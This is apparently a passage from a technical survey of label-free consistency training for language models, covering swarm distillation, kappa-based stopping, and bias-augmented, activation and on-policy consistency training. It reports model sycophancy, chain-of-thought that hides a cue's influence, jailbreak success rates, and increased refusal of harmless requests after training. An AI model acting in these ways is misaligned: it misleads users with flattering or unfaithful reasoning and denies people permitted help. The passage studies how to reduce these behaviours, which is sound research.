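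Self-training was also less reliable than continued pretraining. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with few unlabelled texts but a reasonable number of labels, self-training did worse than training on the labels alone in 33% of settings on IMDb and in 54% to 67% on three other datasets, while continued pretraining never did. Self-training was also more sensitive to unlabelled texts from a different source. When they combined 100 labelled SST-2 excerpts with unlabelled IMDb reviews instead of unlabelled SST-2 excerpts, FlexMatch's score fell from 83.0 to 46.7, while continued pretraining's rose from 85.4 to 88.5.

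Some of the failures look like collapse. Four labelled IMDb reviews did not prevent FlexMatch's score from falling from 57.3 to 33.4 when the number of unlabelled reviews increased from 10 to 500. A classifier that gives every review the same answer scores 33.3, the average of an F1 score of 66.7 for one class and 0 for the other. Shi and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias may explain why self-training fails when labels are scarce.

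Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, found that continued pretraining can substantially lower performance on tasks that involve comparing two sentences.

### Swarm distillation

A pretrained model's answers often depend on how a question is worded, and a consistency loss can penalize these differences. Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) used such a loss in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, in a method called swarm distillation. They cite the semi-supervised work of Bachman, Sajjadi, Miyato, Xie and their colleagues, but they vary the wording of the question instead of the example. Elazar and colleagues had already trained a model to agree across prompts in 2021, but they also used a supervised loss, which turned out to be important. Zhou and colleagues used only the agreement loss.

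A prompt in this method is a template with a space for the example and a list of possible answers. One template might ask whether a sentence is positive or negative, and another whether it is good or bad. The sentence itself does not change, so there is no risk that a paraphrase drops a "not", although the templates do have to ask the same question. Training repeats these steps:

1. Put an unlabelled example into every available prompt.
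2. For each prompt, compute the probability of each possible answer and rescale these probabilities to add up to 1.
3. Shuffle the resulting predictions among the prompts, so that a prediction made under one prompt becomes the target for another.
4. Train the model to match the targets, with a stop-gradient on each target.

Averaged over examples $x$ and pairs of prompts $i$ and $j$, the loss is

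$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\sum_{y}\hat q_i(y\mid x)\,\log p_j(y\mid x).$$

Here $\hat q_i(y\mid x)$ is the rescaled probability of answer $y$ under prompt $i$, and $p_j(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the words for $y$ under prompt $j$. This is almost the same loss as in UDA, where the target always comes from the original input. Swarm distillation uses every prompt as both teacher and student because none of them is the original.

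The loss therefore pulls all predictions towards their average, as *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) later showed. Suppose four prompts give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The average is 0.65, so training moves the fourth prompt's prediction from "no" to "yes". This corrects a mistake if the answer is "yes", but removes the only correct prediction if the answer is "no".

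Zhou and colleagues tested the method on T0, a 3-billion-parameter language model. Its developers had already trained it on many labelled tasks in prompt form, so "without labels" here means without labels for the test tasks. The 11 test datasets covered four new kinds of task: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, choosing the right ending for a text, identifying what a pronoun refers to, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Each dataset had between 4 and 15 ready-made prompts.

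Accuracy rose on 9 of the 11 datasets when Zhou and colleagues averaged the predictions over all prompts. The largest gain was 10.6 percentage points, from 64.6% to 75.2%, on RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs. They had also used RTE's labels to choose the training settings for all the datasets, so this gain may be somewhat inflated. Other gains started from accuracy close to chance. On HellaSwag, which offers four possible endings for each text, accuracy rose from 27.8% to 34.2%. A larger T0 with 11 billion parameters improved by 1.9 to 10.6 points on all four datasets they tried.

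As a control, they trained each prompt on its own prediction, which is self-training with soft labels. This left accuracy on RTE almost unchanged at 64.9%, so the gain there came from agreement between prompts. But agreement was not the only source of improvement. The control reached 32.5% on HellaSwag, and on Story Cloze, another dataset of endings, it scored 89.6% against 87.3% for swarm distillation.

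Ten unlabelled examples were enough for the method to produce a large gain on the two datasets examined, and adding more soon stopped helping. Ten examples without answers can hardly teach a model a new task, so the training probably made T0's existing knowledge usable with more of the prompts.

### Collapse and Fleiss' kappa

Without a supervised loss, a model can reach zero loss by collapsing, for example by answering "yes" with probability 1 under every prompt. In the Π-model, true labels and a slow ramp-up guarded against this. The stop-gradient makes collapse less likely but does not rule it out, so Zhou and colleagues added two other safeguards.

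One guard restricts how far the model can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns only a small correction:

$$W \leftarrow W + \alpha BA .$$

Zhou and colleagues used the smallest possible version, in which $B$ is a single column, $A$ is a single row and α is a fixed scale. A typical matrix in the smaller T0 has about 16.8 million entries, but its correction depends on only 17,408 numbers.

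The other guard stops training before the model collapses. Raw agreement between prompts can't show when to stop, because it is highest after collapse. Zhou and colleagues instead used Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for measuring agreement between human raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e}, \qquad \bar P_e = \sum_k q_k^2 .$$

$\bar P$ is the raw agreement, the probability that two randomly chosen prompts produce the same answer for the same input. $q_k$ is the share of all answers that are $k$, so $\bar P_e$ is the agreement expected if each prompt's answer were drawn at random with those frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

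Suppose a model answers 10 yes-or-no questions under 4 prompts each, giving 40 answers. The prompts agree completely on nine questions and split three to one on the tenth. Three of the six pairs of prompts agree on that question, so its agreement is 0.5 and the average over all ten is 0.95. This is true whether nearly all the answers are "yes" or the answers are fairly balanced, but kappa is very different:

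| | 39 "yes", 1 "no" | 23 "yes", 17 "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.951 | 0.511 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.03 | 0.90 |

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, kappa fell steadily whenever a model collapsed, so they kept the version from just before the final decline. The next table shows how accuracy depended on the two guards for five of the datasets. CB contains sentence pairs, WSC contains pronoun puzzles, and WiC tests word meanings.

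| Accuracy | RTE | CB | Story Cloze | WSC | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 before training | 64.6% | 46.4% | 86.5% | 69.2% | 50.3% |
| Neither guard | 59.6% | 8.9% | 51.5% | 36.5% | 50.0% |
| Low-rank updates only | 54.0% | 44.6% | 87.4% | 36.5% | 50.0% |
| Stopping by kappa only | 75.8% | 35.7% | 86.5% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| Both | 75.2% | 47.6% | 87.3% | 58.3% | 55.4% |

Without low-rank updates or stopping by kappa, the model collapsed on almost all 11 datasets. Its 8.9% accuracy on CB is far below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, probably because the model settled on the rarest one. Low-rank updates prevented collapse on some datasets but not on others. Stopping by kappa helped more on RTE and WSC, and using both worked best overall.

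### What kappa cannot detect

Kappa is calculated only from the model's answers, so it doesn't measure whether they are right. In the balanced example, if the majority answer to each question is correct, 39 of the 40 answers are right. If every "yes" becomes "no" and every "no" becomes "yes", only one is right, but kappa is still 0.90. Kappa also stays the same if the model swaps its answers to one question with its answers to another, like the classifier that swapped a hundred cats with a hundred dogs.

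This happened on WSC, where swarm distillation with both guards raised kappa from 0.255 to 0.462 while accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3%. An earlier checkpoint was better, but Zhou and colleagues could identify it only with the true labels. Kappa and accuracy moved in opposite directions on 5 of the 11 datasets. On three of those five, including CB, the answers became more accurate but less consistent.

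Kappa can also be low for an accurate model. If the correct answer to all ten questions in the example is "yes", the model with 39 "yes" answers is 97.5% accurate, but its kappa is about −0.03. Hejabi and colleagues avoided kappa because it depends on how common each answer is. They reported raw agreement along with F1 scores, which require true labels.

### Later tests of swarm distillation

The method improved T0 in 2022 but has done less well on newer models. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) applied it to three Llama-2 chat models, using 10,000 open-ended requests and their paraphrases instead of classification tasks. Performance became more even across paraphrases but fell on average. For the largest model, the standard deviation between paraphrases fell from 15.6 to 14.8 and the average score from 29.2 to 26.4. The paper suggests this happened because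 the models overfitted to their own outputs, which may be noisier or worse than their original training data.

Hejabi and colleagues repeated the test on the original 11 datasets with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a newer model of about the same size as the smaller T0. Swarm distillation raised the average F1 score by only 1.4 points, and raw agreement fell by 0.4 points. On RTE, where T0 had gained 10.6 points in accuracy, Qwen gained 0.4 points in F1.

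Flip-Flop Consistency replaces the average with a vote. If more than half of the prompts give the same answer, that answer becomes a hard pseudo-label for all of them. Otherwise, the method skips the example. A second loss moves the predictions from less confident and disagreeing prompts towards those from the most confident prompts in the majority. Together, the two losses raised the average F1 score by 8.9 points and agreement by 11.6. The vote alone raised F1 by 8.4 points and agreement by 11.7, so it accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

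The vote helps only if the majority is usually right. Qwen did poorly on CB, WSC and WiC before training, and its majority answers there were unreliable. Flip-Flop Consistency raised agreement on all three, but F1 barely changed on CB and fell slightly on the other two. Hejabi and colleagues also used labelled examples to decide which version of the trained model to keep, so the full procedure still uses labels even though the loss doesn't.

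*Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2025) applies label-free agreement losses at test time, using several equivalent versions of a single input, to models that process both images and text. Zhou and colleagues had already found that training on the unlabelled test examples worked about as well as training on a separate set.

### When soft labels collapse and hard ones do not

Soft pseudo-labels limit the growth of a model's confidence in its own mistakes, but speech recognition shows that they aren't always the safer choice. In *Continuous Soft Pseudo-Labeling in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Collobert and colleagues used a network that divides a recording into short frames. For each frame, it predicts a distribution over characters and a blank, which adds no character. Removing repeated characters and blanks from the sequence of predictions produces the transcript.

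They trained this network on labelled speech and on pseudo-labels that it kept producing during training. A hard pseudo-label was a complete transcript, and the loss allowed any arrangement of characters and blanks over the frames that yielded that transcript. A soft pseudo-label was the full distribution for each frame, and the network had to match every one of these distributions. They expected soft labels to work better because soft labels contain more information.

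Training with soft labels instead often diverged. The probability of the blank rose in every frame until the network transcribed nothing. With 100 hours of labelled speech, Likhomanenko and colleagues could stabilize training by updating the targets more slowly, but the word error rate on the harder test set was still 9.5%, compared with 8.2% for hard labels. With 10 hours, they could not train with soft labels alone. Hard labels gave a word error rate of 19.3%, compared with 58.4% for training on the labelled speech without pseudo-labels.

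They hypothesize that a hard label forces the frames to form a coherent transcript together, while a soft label treats each frame separately and makes the trivial solution easy to reach. Training was also stable when they drew each frame's character at random from the network's distribution and converted the result into a transcript. This suggests that stability came from training on a whole transcript, not from choosing the most probable one. Mixing some hard labels into the soft ones also helped, but the results were still slightly worse than with hard labels alone.

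The collapse also depended on the targets changing with the network, since soft labels from a fixed teacher were stable. The labelled speech did not prevent collapse, because the network could memorize it while producing blanks for the unlabelled recordings.

### Keeping an ordinary loss beside the consistency term

Collapse remains a problem for recent models. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained MedGemma-4B to give the same answer to two wordings of a question about a chest X-ray. With the consistency loss alone, the model collapsed to answering "Yes" to every question within the first pass through the data, even though they used low-rank updates. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they did not use a stop-gradient or kappa-based early stopping.

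They then added a cross-entropy term to the loss, using the true answers for 500 pairs of questions. The share of test questions whose answer changed with the wording fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, which could be due to chance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) likewise tests disagreement between prompt templates as an additional term in the loss.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a general form for such objectives. Take a group of related inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and let the model generate an answer $y_i$ to each. A function φ scores how well the answers fit together, and training should raise its expected value:

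$$\mathbb{E}_{y_i\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)}\big[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big].$$

For two wordings of one question, φ could be 0 if the answers have the same meaning and −1 if they don't. Pres and colleagues argue that optimizing this alone invites trivial solutions, so they combine it with an ordinary objective $J(\theta)$ that scores answers one at a time. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

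$$\max_\theta\;\Big\{J(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big]\Big\}.$$

Alternatively, one can maximize $J$ subject to the consistency requirement, or find the consistent distribution closest to the model's current one and train the model towards it.

When answers are open-ended, a model can achieve consistency trivially without repeating the same sentence every time. Pres and colleagues warn that it may become so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They therefore suggest combining consistency training with an objective that rewards helpful and specific answers, or with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Such a penalty needs no labels and discourages collapse, but it also favours keeping the original model's mistakes, whereas true labels can discourage collapse and correct mistakes too.

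The choice of φ can also rule out some trivial solutions by requiring opposite, rather than identical, answers to a statement and its negation. A model that answers "true" to everything violates this requirement, but a model that meets it would still meet it if every answer were reversed.

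## Training a model to answer a biased prompt as it answers a neutral one

Swarm distillation treats all wordings of a question equally and pulls their answers towards the average. But sometimes a model's answer to one version of a prompt is more reliable than its answer to another. Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user's stated view when that view is wrong. If a model answers a plain question correctly but changes its answer when the user suggests a wrong one, its answer to the plain question can serve as the training target for the version with the suggestion. The plain question is called the clean prompt, and the same question with an added cue that should not change the answer is called the wrapped prompt.

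### Bias-augmented consistency training

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The paper focuses mainly on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. A cue can change this reasoning without being mentioned in it. In one example, GPT-3.5 reasoned that oil spills reduce the supply of nutrients and chose option A. When the prompt hinted at B, the model argued that oil breaks down and increases the supply. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that followed a cue and found that the reasoning rarely mentioned the cue's influence.

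BCT has three steps:

1. Give the model a clean question and sample a response.
2. Add a cue to the question that points to a random answer option.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the response from step 1 when it receives the wrapped prompt.

Suppose a user asks a model which gas the body's cells use to release energy from food, and the model reasons its way to "oxygen". A biased version of the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is carbon dioxide. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to respond to the biased prompt with its original reasoning and answer. The method needs no labels because nobody has to check that answer. But if the model had originally answered "nitrogen", BCT would have trained it to repeat the error.

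The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the tokens of the response. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives a formal version, which for one wrapped prompt is

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is the wrapped prompt, $y$ is the sampled response and $\theta_0$ is the model's parameters before training.

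Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such pairs, half with reasoning and half with only an answer. They added 10,000 ordinary instructions, also paired with the model's own responses, so that it would keep following instructions. They also trained a control model on clean prompts paired with the model's own responses to them, to measure how much of any change comes from self-training alone.

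### Nine biases, one of them in training

Training used only one kind of cue, a user's suggested answer, worded in many ways. The tests used new questions and nine kinds of bias. For most of these biases, Chua and colleagues measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt pointed to it. For example, GPT-3.5 chose that option 12.5% of the time without a cue and 35.5% with a user's suggestion, a difference of 23 percentage points. For two biases, "Are you sure?" and option order, they measured how often the answer changed.

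| Bias | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| The model has to explain a wrong answer that appears to be its own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| An earlier example gives the same question with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
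| Black squares mark the right answers in the examples, then a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| The examples suggest judging a bet by its outcome instead of its odds | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| The prompt contains an irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| The order of two options changes | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight biases not in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the effect of a suggested answer by 86% and the average effect of the other eight biases by 37%. The control reduced them by 28% and 12%, so part of the improvement came from further training on the model's own responses. When BCT used only one wording of the user's suggestion, it reduced the average effect of the other eight biases by 20% instead of 37%. Image researchers had likewise found that consistency training works better with more varied augmentation.

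BCT did little to reduce the influence of a wrong argument in the prompt, perhaps because the model copies the faulty steps instead of just favouring an option. It had almost no effect on sensitivity to the order of options, a bias that has no neutral prompt because options always appear in some order. It also didn't make the model more consistent across ten paraphrases of the same question. Learning to ignore one kind of irrelevant feature therefore doesn't make a model ignore all of them.

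BCT also reduces errors that people would struggle to notice. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to biased prompts contained coherent reasoning that led to the biased answer. BCT reduced this to 15.1%. A person grading one response at a time might reward such reasoning, but comparing it with the model's response to the neutral prompt reveals the change.

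### Matching activations instead of words

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested BCT on newer models and added a version that works inside the network. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. At every token position, it maintains a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and updates. These numbers are activations, which are values a network computes on the way to its output.

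Irpan and colleagues first tested whether making the activations consistent would help. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on a clean prompt. Then, while the model processed the wrapped prompt, they replaced its activations with the recorded ones at every layer and prompt position. The model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. Replacing the activations at only one layer gave 65%.

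This procedure, activation patching, requires the clean prompt every time. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model to produce similar activations by itself:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x}) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big)\big\rVert^2 .$$

$h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $l$, and sg is a stop-gradient. The average covers all layers but only the token positions in the suffix that the two prompts share. For example, if the user's remark comes before the question, the average includes the question's positions. Training on all positions was unstable. ACT uses only prompts, so it has no target responses.

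Irpan and colleagues measured sycophancy by adding wrong suggestions to MMLU questions, and measured any loss of accuracy with the same test without suggestions. They also compared BCT with fine-tuning on stale data, here the responses GPT-3.5 had produced for Chua and colleagues. Each cell shows the percentage of wrong suggestions the model avoided, followed by its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions.

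| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | Stale data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

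BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally on the four Gemma models, and accuracy usually stayed the same or rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less sycophantic to begin with. BCT reduced its sycophancy by 3.2 percentage points and lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points, while ACT reduced sycophancy by only 0.7 points and lowered accuracy by 2.5. Training on stale data lowered Gemini's accuracy by almost 24 points. A strong model can lose abilities when it learns to imitate a weaker one, which is a practical reason to let a model supply its own targets. Old responses can also reflect guidelines that the developer has since changed.

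BCT and ACT seem to change the model in different ways. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the activations for clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart, even though the responses became more similar. ACT brought the activations together but barely lowered BCT's loss.

Irpan and colleagues also applied both methods to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse. BCT was much more effective. On one test set, it cut the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it to 52.2%. However, BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On a set of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, the share that Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

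### How BCT compares with FixMatch

Irpan and colleagues trace their work to consistency regularization and cite UDA. BCT's design is even closer to FixMatch. The clean prompt corresponds to the weakly augmented image, and the wrapped prompt to the strongly augmented one.

| | FixMatch | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the target | Current network | Initial weights |
| Input for target / prediction | Weakly / strongly augmented image | Clean / wrapped prompt |
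| Change to the target | Hard label | One sampled response |
| Filter | Confidence of at least 0.95 | Usually none |
| Time of labelling | Every update | Once, before training |
| Loss on true labels | Yes | No |

FixMatch takes its targets from the network it is training, so a wrong pseudo-label can reinforce itself. BCT avoids this feedback loop by keeping its targets fixed during training, so new errors the model learns never become targets. The loop would return if a developer used the trained model to generate targets for another round of training.

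Fixed targets also guard against collapse, because they differ from question to question and a model that gave the same response to every prompt would have a high loss. Soft labels in speech recognition were likewise stable when they came from a fixed teacher. Fixed targets help explain why BCT works without the labelled loss that image methods rely on.

Sampling has another useful property. Averaged over all the responses that the initial model might give, the loss is

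$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})\big] = H\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x),\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})\big).$$

This is UDA's consistency loss with a frozen teacher and no sharpening. If the initial model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, the loss is lowest when the trained model answers in the same proportions on the wrapped prompt. BCT therefore does not, on average, push the model towards certainty. However, each question may have only one sampled response, and a model that memorizes it can become overconfident. Always choosing the initial model's most probable response, instead of sampling, would also make A a hard label.

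BCT does not directly correct answers that the model already got wrong on the clean prompt. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the clean training questions ranged from 58.6% to 91.1% across the four datasets. Given the number of questions from each, roughly 22% of the targets were wrong, and Chua and colleagues trained on them along with the rest. In Wei and colleagues' theorem, a student can correct an example's wrong pseudo-label if enough of the example's neighbours are labelled correctly. BCT uses the same target response for every wrapped version of a question, so if that response is wrong, none of the versions has a correct label. The model could correct the answer only through what it learns from other questions.

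The test results fit this account. Before training, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 61.7% on clean prompts and 48.0% when the user suggested a wrong answer. BCT raised accuracy on the biased prompts to 59.0%, recovering most of the difference. Accuracy on clean prompts fell to 59.4%, so the training did not appear to add knowledge.

A filter can remove some bad targets. For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts for which the model refused the clean version and complied with the wrapped one. They warn that without such a filter, consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe. This filter depends on whether the model refused or complied, whereas FixMatch's threshold depends only on the network's confidence. For factual questions, an equivalent filter would need the correct answers.

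### Renewing the student's samples

BCT trains the model on responses it wrote to the clean prompt. When the model later answers a wrapped prompt, it may begin a sentence of a kind that never occurs in those responses, such as one about what the user seems to want. BCT has not trained it to continue from such a sentence.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this by training on the student's own current responses. Their method, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), starts with two identical copies of a model, one of which stays frozen as the teacher. Each update has three steps:

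1. The student receives the wrapped prompt and generates several responses.
2. The teacher receives the clean prompt and calculates how probable it finds each token of those responses.
3. The update makes tokens less probable if the student favours them more than the teacher does, and more probable if it favours them less.

For token $y_t$, the difference is

$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

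where $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the difference is log 6, or about 1.8, so training discourages the token. With 0.3 and 0.8 it is about −1.0, and training encourages the token.

These differences, summed over a response and averaged over the student's samples, equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's. BCT minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction. Both losses are lowest when the student answers the wrapped prompt exactly as the teacher answers the clean one. In practice, this loss compares the student and teacher on the student's responses, while BCT compares them on the teacher's.

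The training data contained 14,222 wrapped prompts based on 4,998 questions. On 6,000 new wrapped prompts, three models chose the user's wrong suggestion 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. OPCT left accuracy on clean prompts essentially unchanged and damaged other abilities less than BCT did. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, BCT lowered scores on three tests of science, mathematics and instruction following by 15 to 35 percentage points, while scores after OPCT stayed within about 7 points of the original model's. Both methods stopped nearly all jailbreak attacks from a fixed set, but OPCT better resisted an attacker that adapted to each model.

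Some of OPCT's advantage may come from the amount and type of data. In the sycophancy experiments, BCT reused the single most probable response to each question for every wrapped version, while OPCT drew four random responses for each wrapped prompt. A comparison with several random BCT targets per question would isolate the effect of using the student's own text. Three OPCT sycophancy runs took about 48 hours, compared with 2.5 hours for six BCT runs.

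The teacher stays fixed while the student's samples change throughout training, so OPCT keeps BCT's protection against a feedback loop. It also keeps BCT's main weakness, which is that the teacher can be wrong. In one of the paper's training examples, the user suggests option D, which the dataset counts as wrong. The teacher, which receives only the plain question, also chooses D, so the comparison does not push the student away from that answer.

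Han and colleagues also used OPCT to make models mention safety risks. The teacher's prompt contained extra information, such as the fact that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, while the student's prompt only asked for a snack recipe. OPCT outperformed fine-tuning on the teacher's responses for two of three models and matched it for the third. The teacher's answer is better here because its prompt has more information, so the method can also train a model to use knowledge from a prompt, in addition to training it to ignore distractions.

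### Other internal targets

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, looked for better internal targets than the residual stream. Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts. The attention part gathers information from other positions in the text through several units called heads, each of which computes a weight for every earlier token. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each position separately.

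MLP consistency training compares the activations inside the MLP. If $h$ is the list of activations at one position in the clean prompt and $\tilde{h}$ is the list at the matching position in the wrapped prompt, the loss is

$$1 - \frac{\tilde{h}\cdot h}{\lVert\tilde{h}\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert},$$

averaged over positions and layers. It is zero when both lists have the same proportions, whatever their overall size. Attention consistency training compares the weights that each head gives to other tokens. These add up to 1, so the method can measure the difference between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

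$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

This measure stays finite even when one distribution gives a token no weight at all.

The teacher's weights stay fixed in both methods. Gautam and colleagues trained only low-rank corrections to the attention weights, so one copy of the model can serve as both teacher and student. Switching the corrections off restores the original model, which then processes the clean prompt and supplies the target.

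They trained five models on 4,000 sycophancy prompts each and measured how much of the original bias remained on new prompts. On average, 1.9% remained after attention consistency training and 19% after MLP consistency training. The results for individual models imply averages of about 4% for activation consistency training (ACT) and 78% for bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method and found that BCT matched ACT, so BCT's weak result here may reflect the training set-up more than the method.

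The near-perfect scores for ignoring a suggested option in multiple-choice questions also did not carry over to another kind of sycophancy, agreeing with a user's opinions. A separate test measures whether a model endorses an opinion the user has stated, with 50% indicating no sycophancy. The five models averaged about 90% before training and 84% after attention consistency training.

Internal targets also require a matching position in the clean prompt. Gautam and colleagues studied conversations in which Gemma 3 27B begins to produce responses that resemble distress after a user rejects every answer. No single remark causes this, and most of the conversation has no counterpart in the clean prompt. ACT and both new methods made the problem worse, while BCT, which specifies the desired words directly, almost eliminated it. They recommend internal targets for cues that developers can cleanly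 remove from a prompt, and BCT for problems that develop over a whole response or conversation.

Teaching a model to ignore something in one situation can be harmful in another. After BCT taught Gemma to stay calm and cooperative under rejection, harmful requests succeeded 87% of the time on one test, up from 49%. In another test, biographical facts in the prompt led the model to adopt a persona. MLP consistency training stopped it from adopting harmful personas, but also made its responses worse when the facts described harmless people such as scientists and artists. BCT stopped the harmful personas without this loss. Consistency training can also strengthen misbehaviour that a model already has, including sycophancy.

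### When a cue is evidence

All these methods assume that the cue is irrelevant, just as image methods assume that augmentation preserves the label. Sohn and colleagues point out that strongly augmented images almost certainly fall outside the natural data, so nobody expects the distortion to carry information about the class. The assumption is harder to defend for a user's remark, because people do write prompts with opinions in them, and those opinions are sometimes right.

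Two recent papers therefore treat the remark as evidence. *BASIL* (2025) compares how a model's stated probabilities change after a user gives an opinion with how they should change under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief. It also attributes the same opinion to someone else, which helps separate the influence of the evidence from that of the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as moving further towards the user's belief than its value as evidence justifies. On this view, a model should often move somewhat towards the user's belief.

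Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.7 and option B a probability of 0.3, and the user suggests B. If users are right 60% of the time on such questions, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of B by 0.6/0.4, which raises its probability to 0.39. The model should be less certain but still answer A. If the user is an expert who is right 90% of the time, the probability of B rises to 0.79, and the model should change its answer. BCT's target gives B a probability of 0.3 in both cases.

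Whether a model should ignore the user's suggestion depends on how reliable users are, which the model learns from its training data. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested option at random, so it carried no information and ignoring it was the right policy on their data. They still trained the model to reject some correct suggestions. With four options per question, a random suggestion is right a quarter of the time, and about 22% of the clean responses used as targets were wrong, so in roughly 5% of the pairs the user was right and the target was wrong. In Han and colleagues' data, every suggestion was wrong. A model could learn from such data that users are unreliable, which is a poor assumption outside the benchmark.

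The tests can hide this problem. The "Are you sure?" test includes only questions that the model first answered correctly, so any changed answer counts as a failure. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, even though it would also ignore every valid correction. Chua and colleagues found signs that BCT taught the model to ignore too much. On tasks that require following unusual instructions, such as repeating a text without correcting its mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The control's accuracy fell to 49.5%, so self-training alone explains less than half of the decline.

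One remedy would be to also train on prompts with cues that should change the answer, such as a reliable correction, using targets that take those cues into account. The clean prompt cannot supply these targets because it lacks the new information. They would have to come from people, a trusted source, or a prompt that explains how reliable the user is.

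## Majority answers as pseudo-labels in reinforcement learning

Bias-augmented consistency training needs a second version of the prompt that the model answers better, and an ordinary mathematics problem has no such version. But if a model answers the problem many times, the most common answer tends to be more accurate than a single attempt. Several groups have therefore used this majority answer as the target in reinforcement learning. This can raise accuracy almost as much as training on true labels, but it can also reduce accuracy to zero.

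### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a test without using the answers. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), repeats these steps:

1. Sample 64 responses to a question and extract the final answer from each.
2. Take the most frequent answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the others.
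4. Update the model on 32 of the responses, making those with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less probable.
5. Continue with the updated model, which will produce new responses and a new label.

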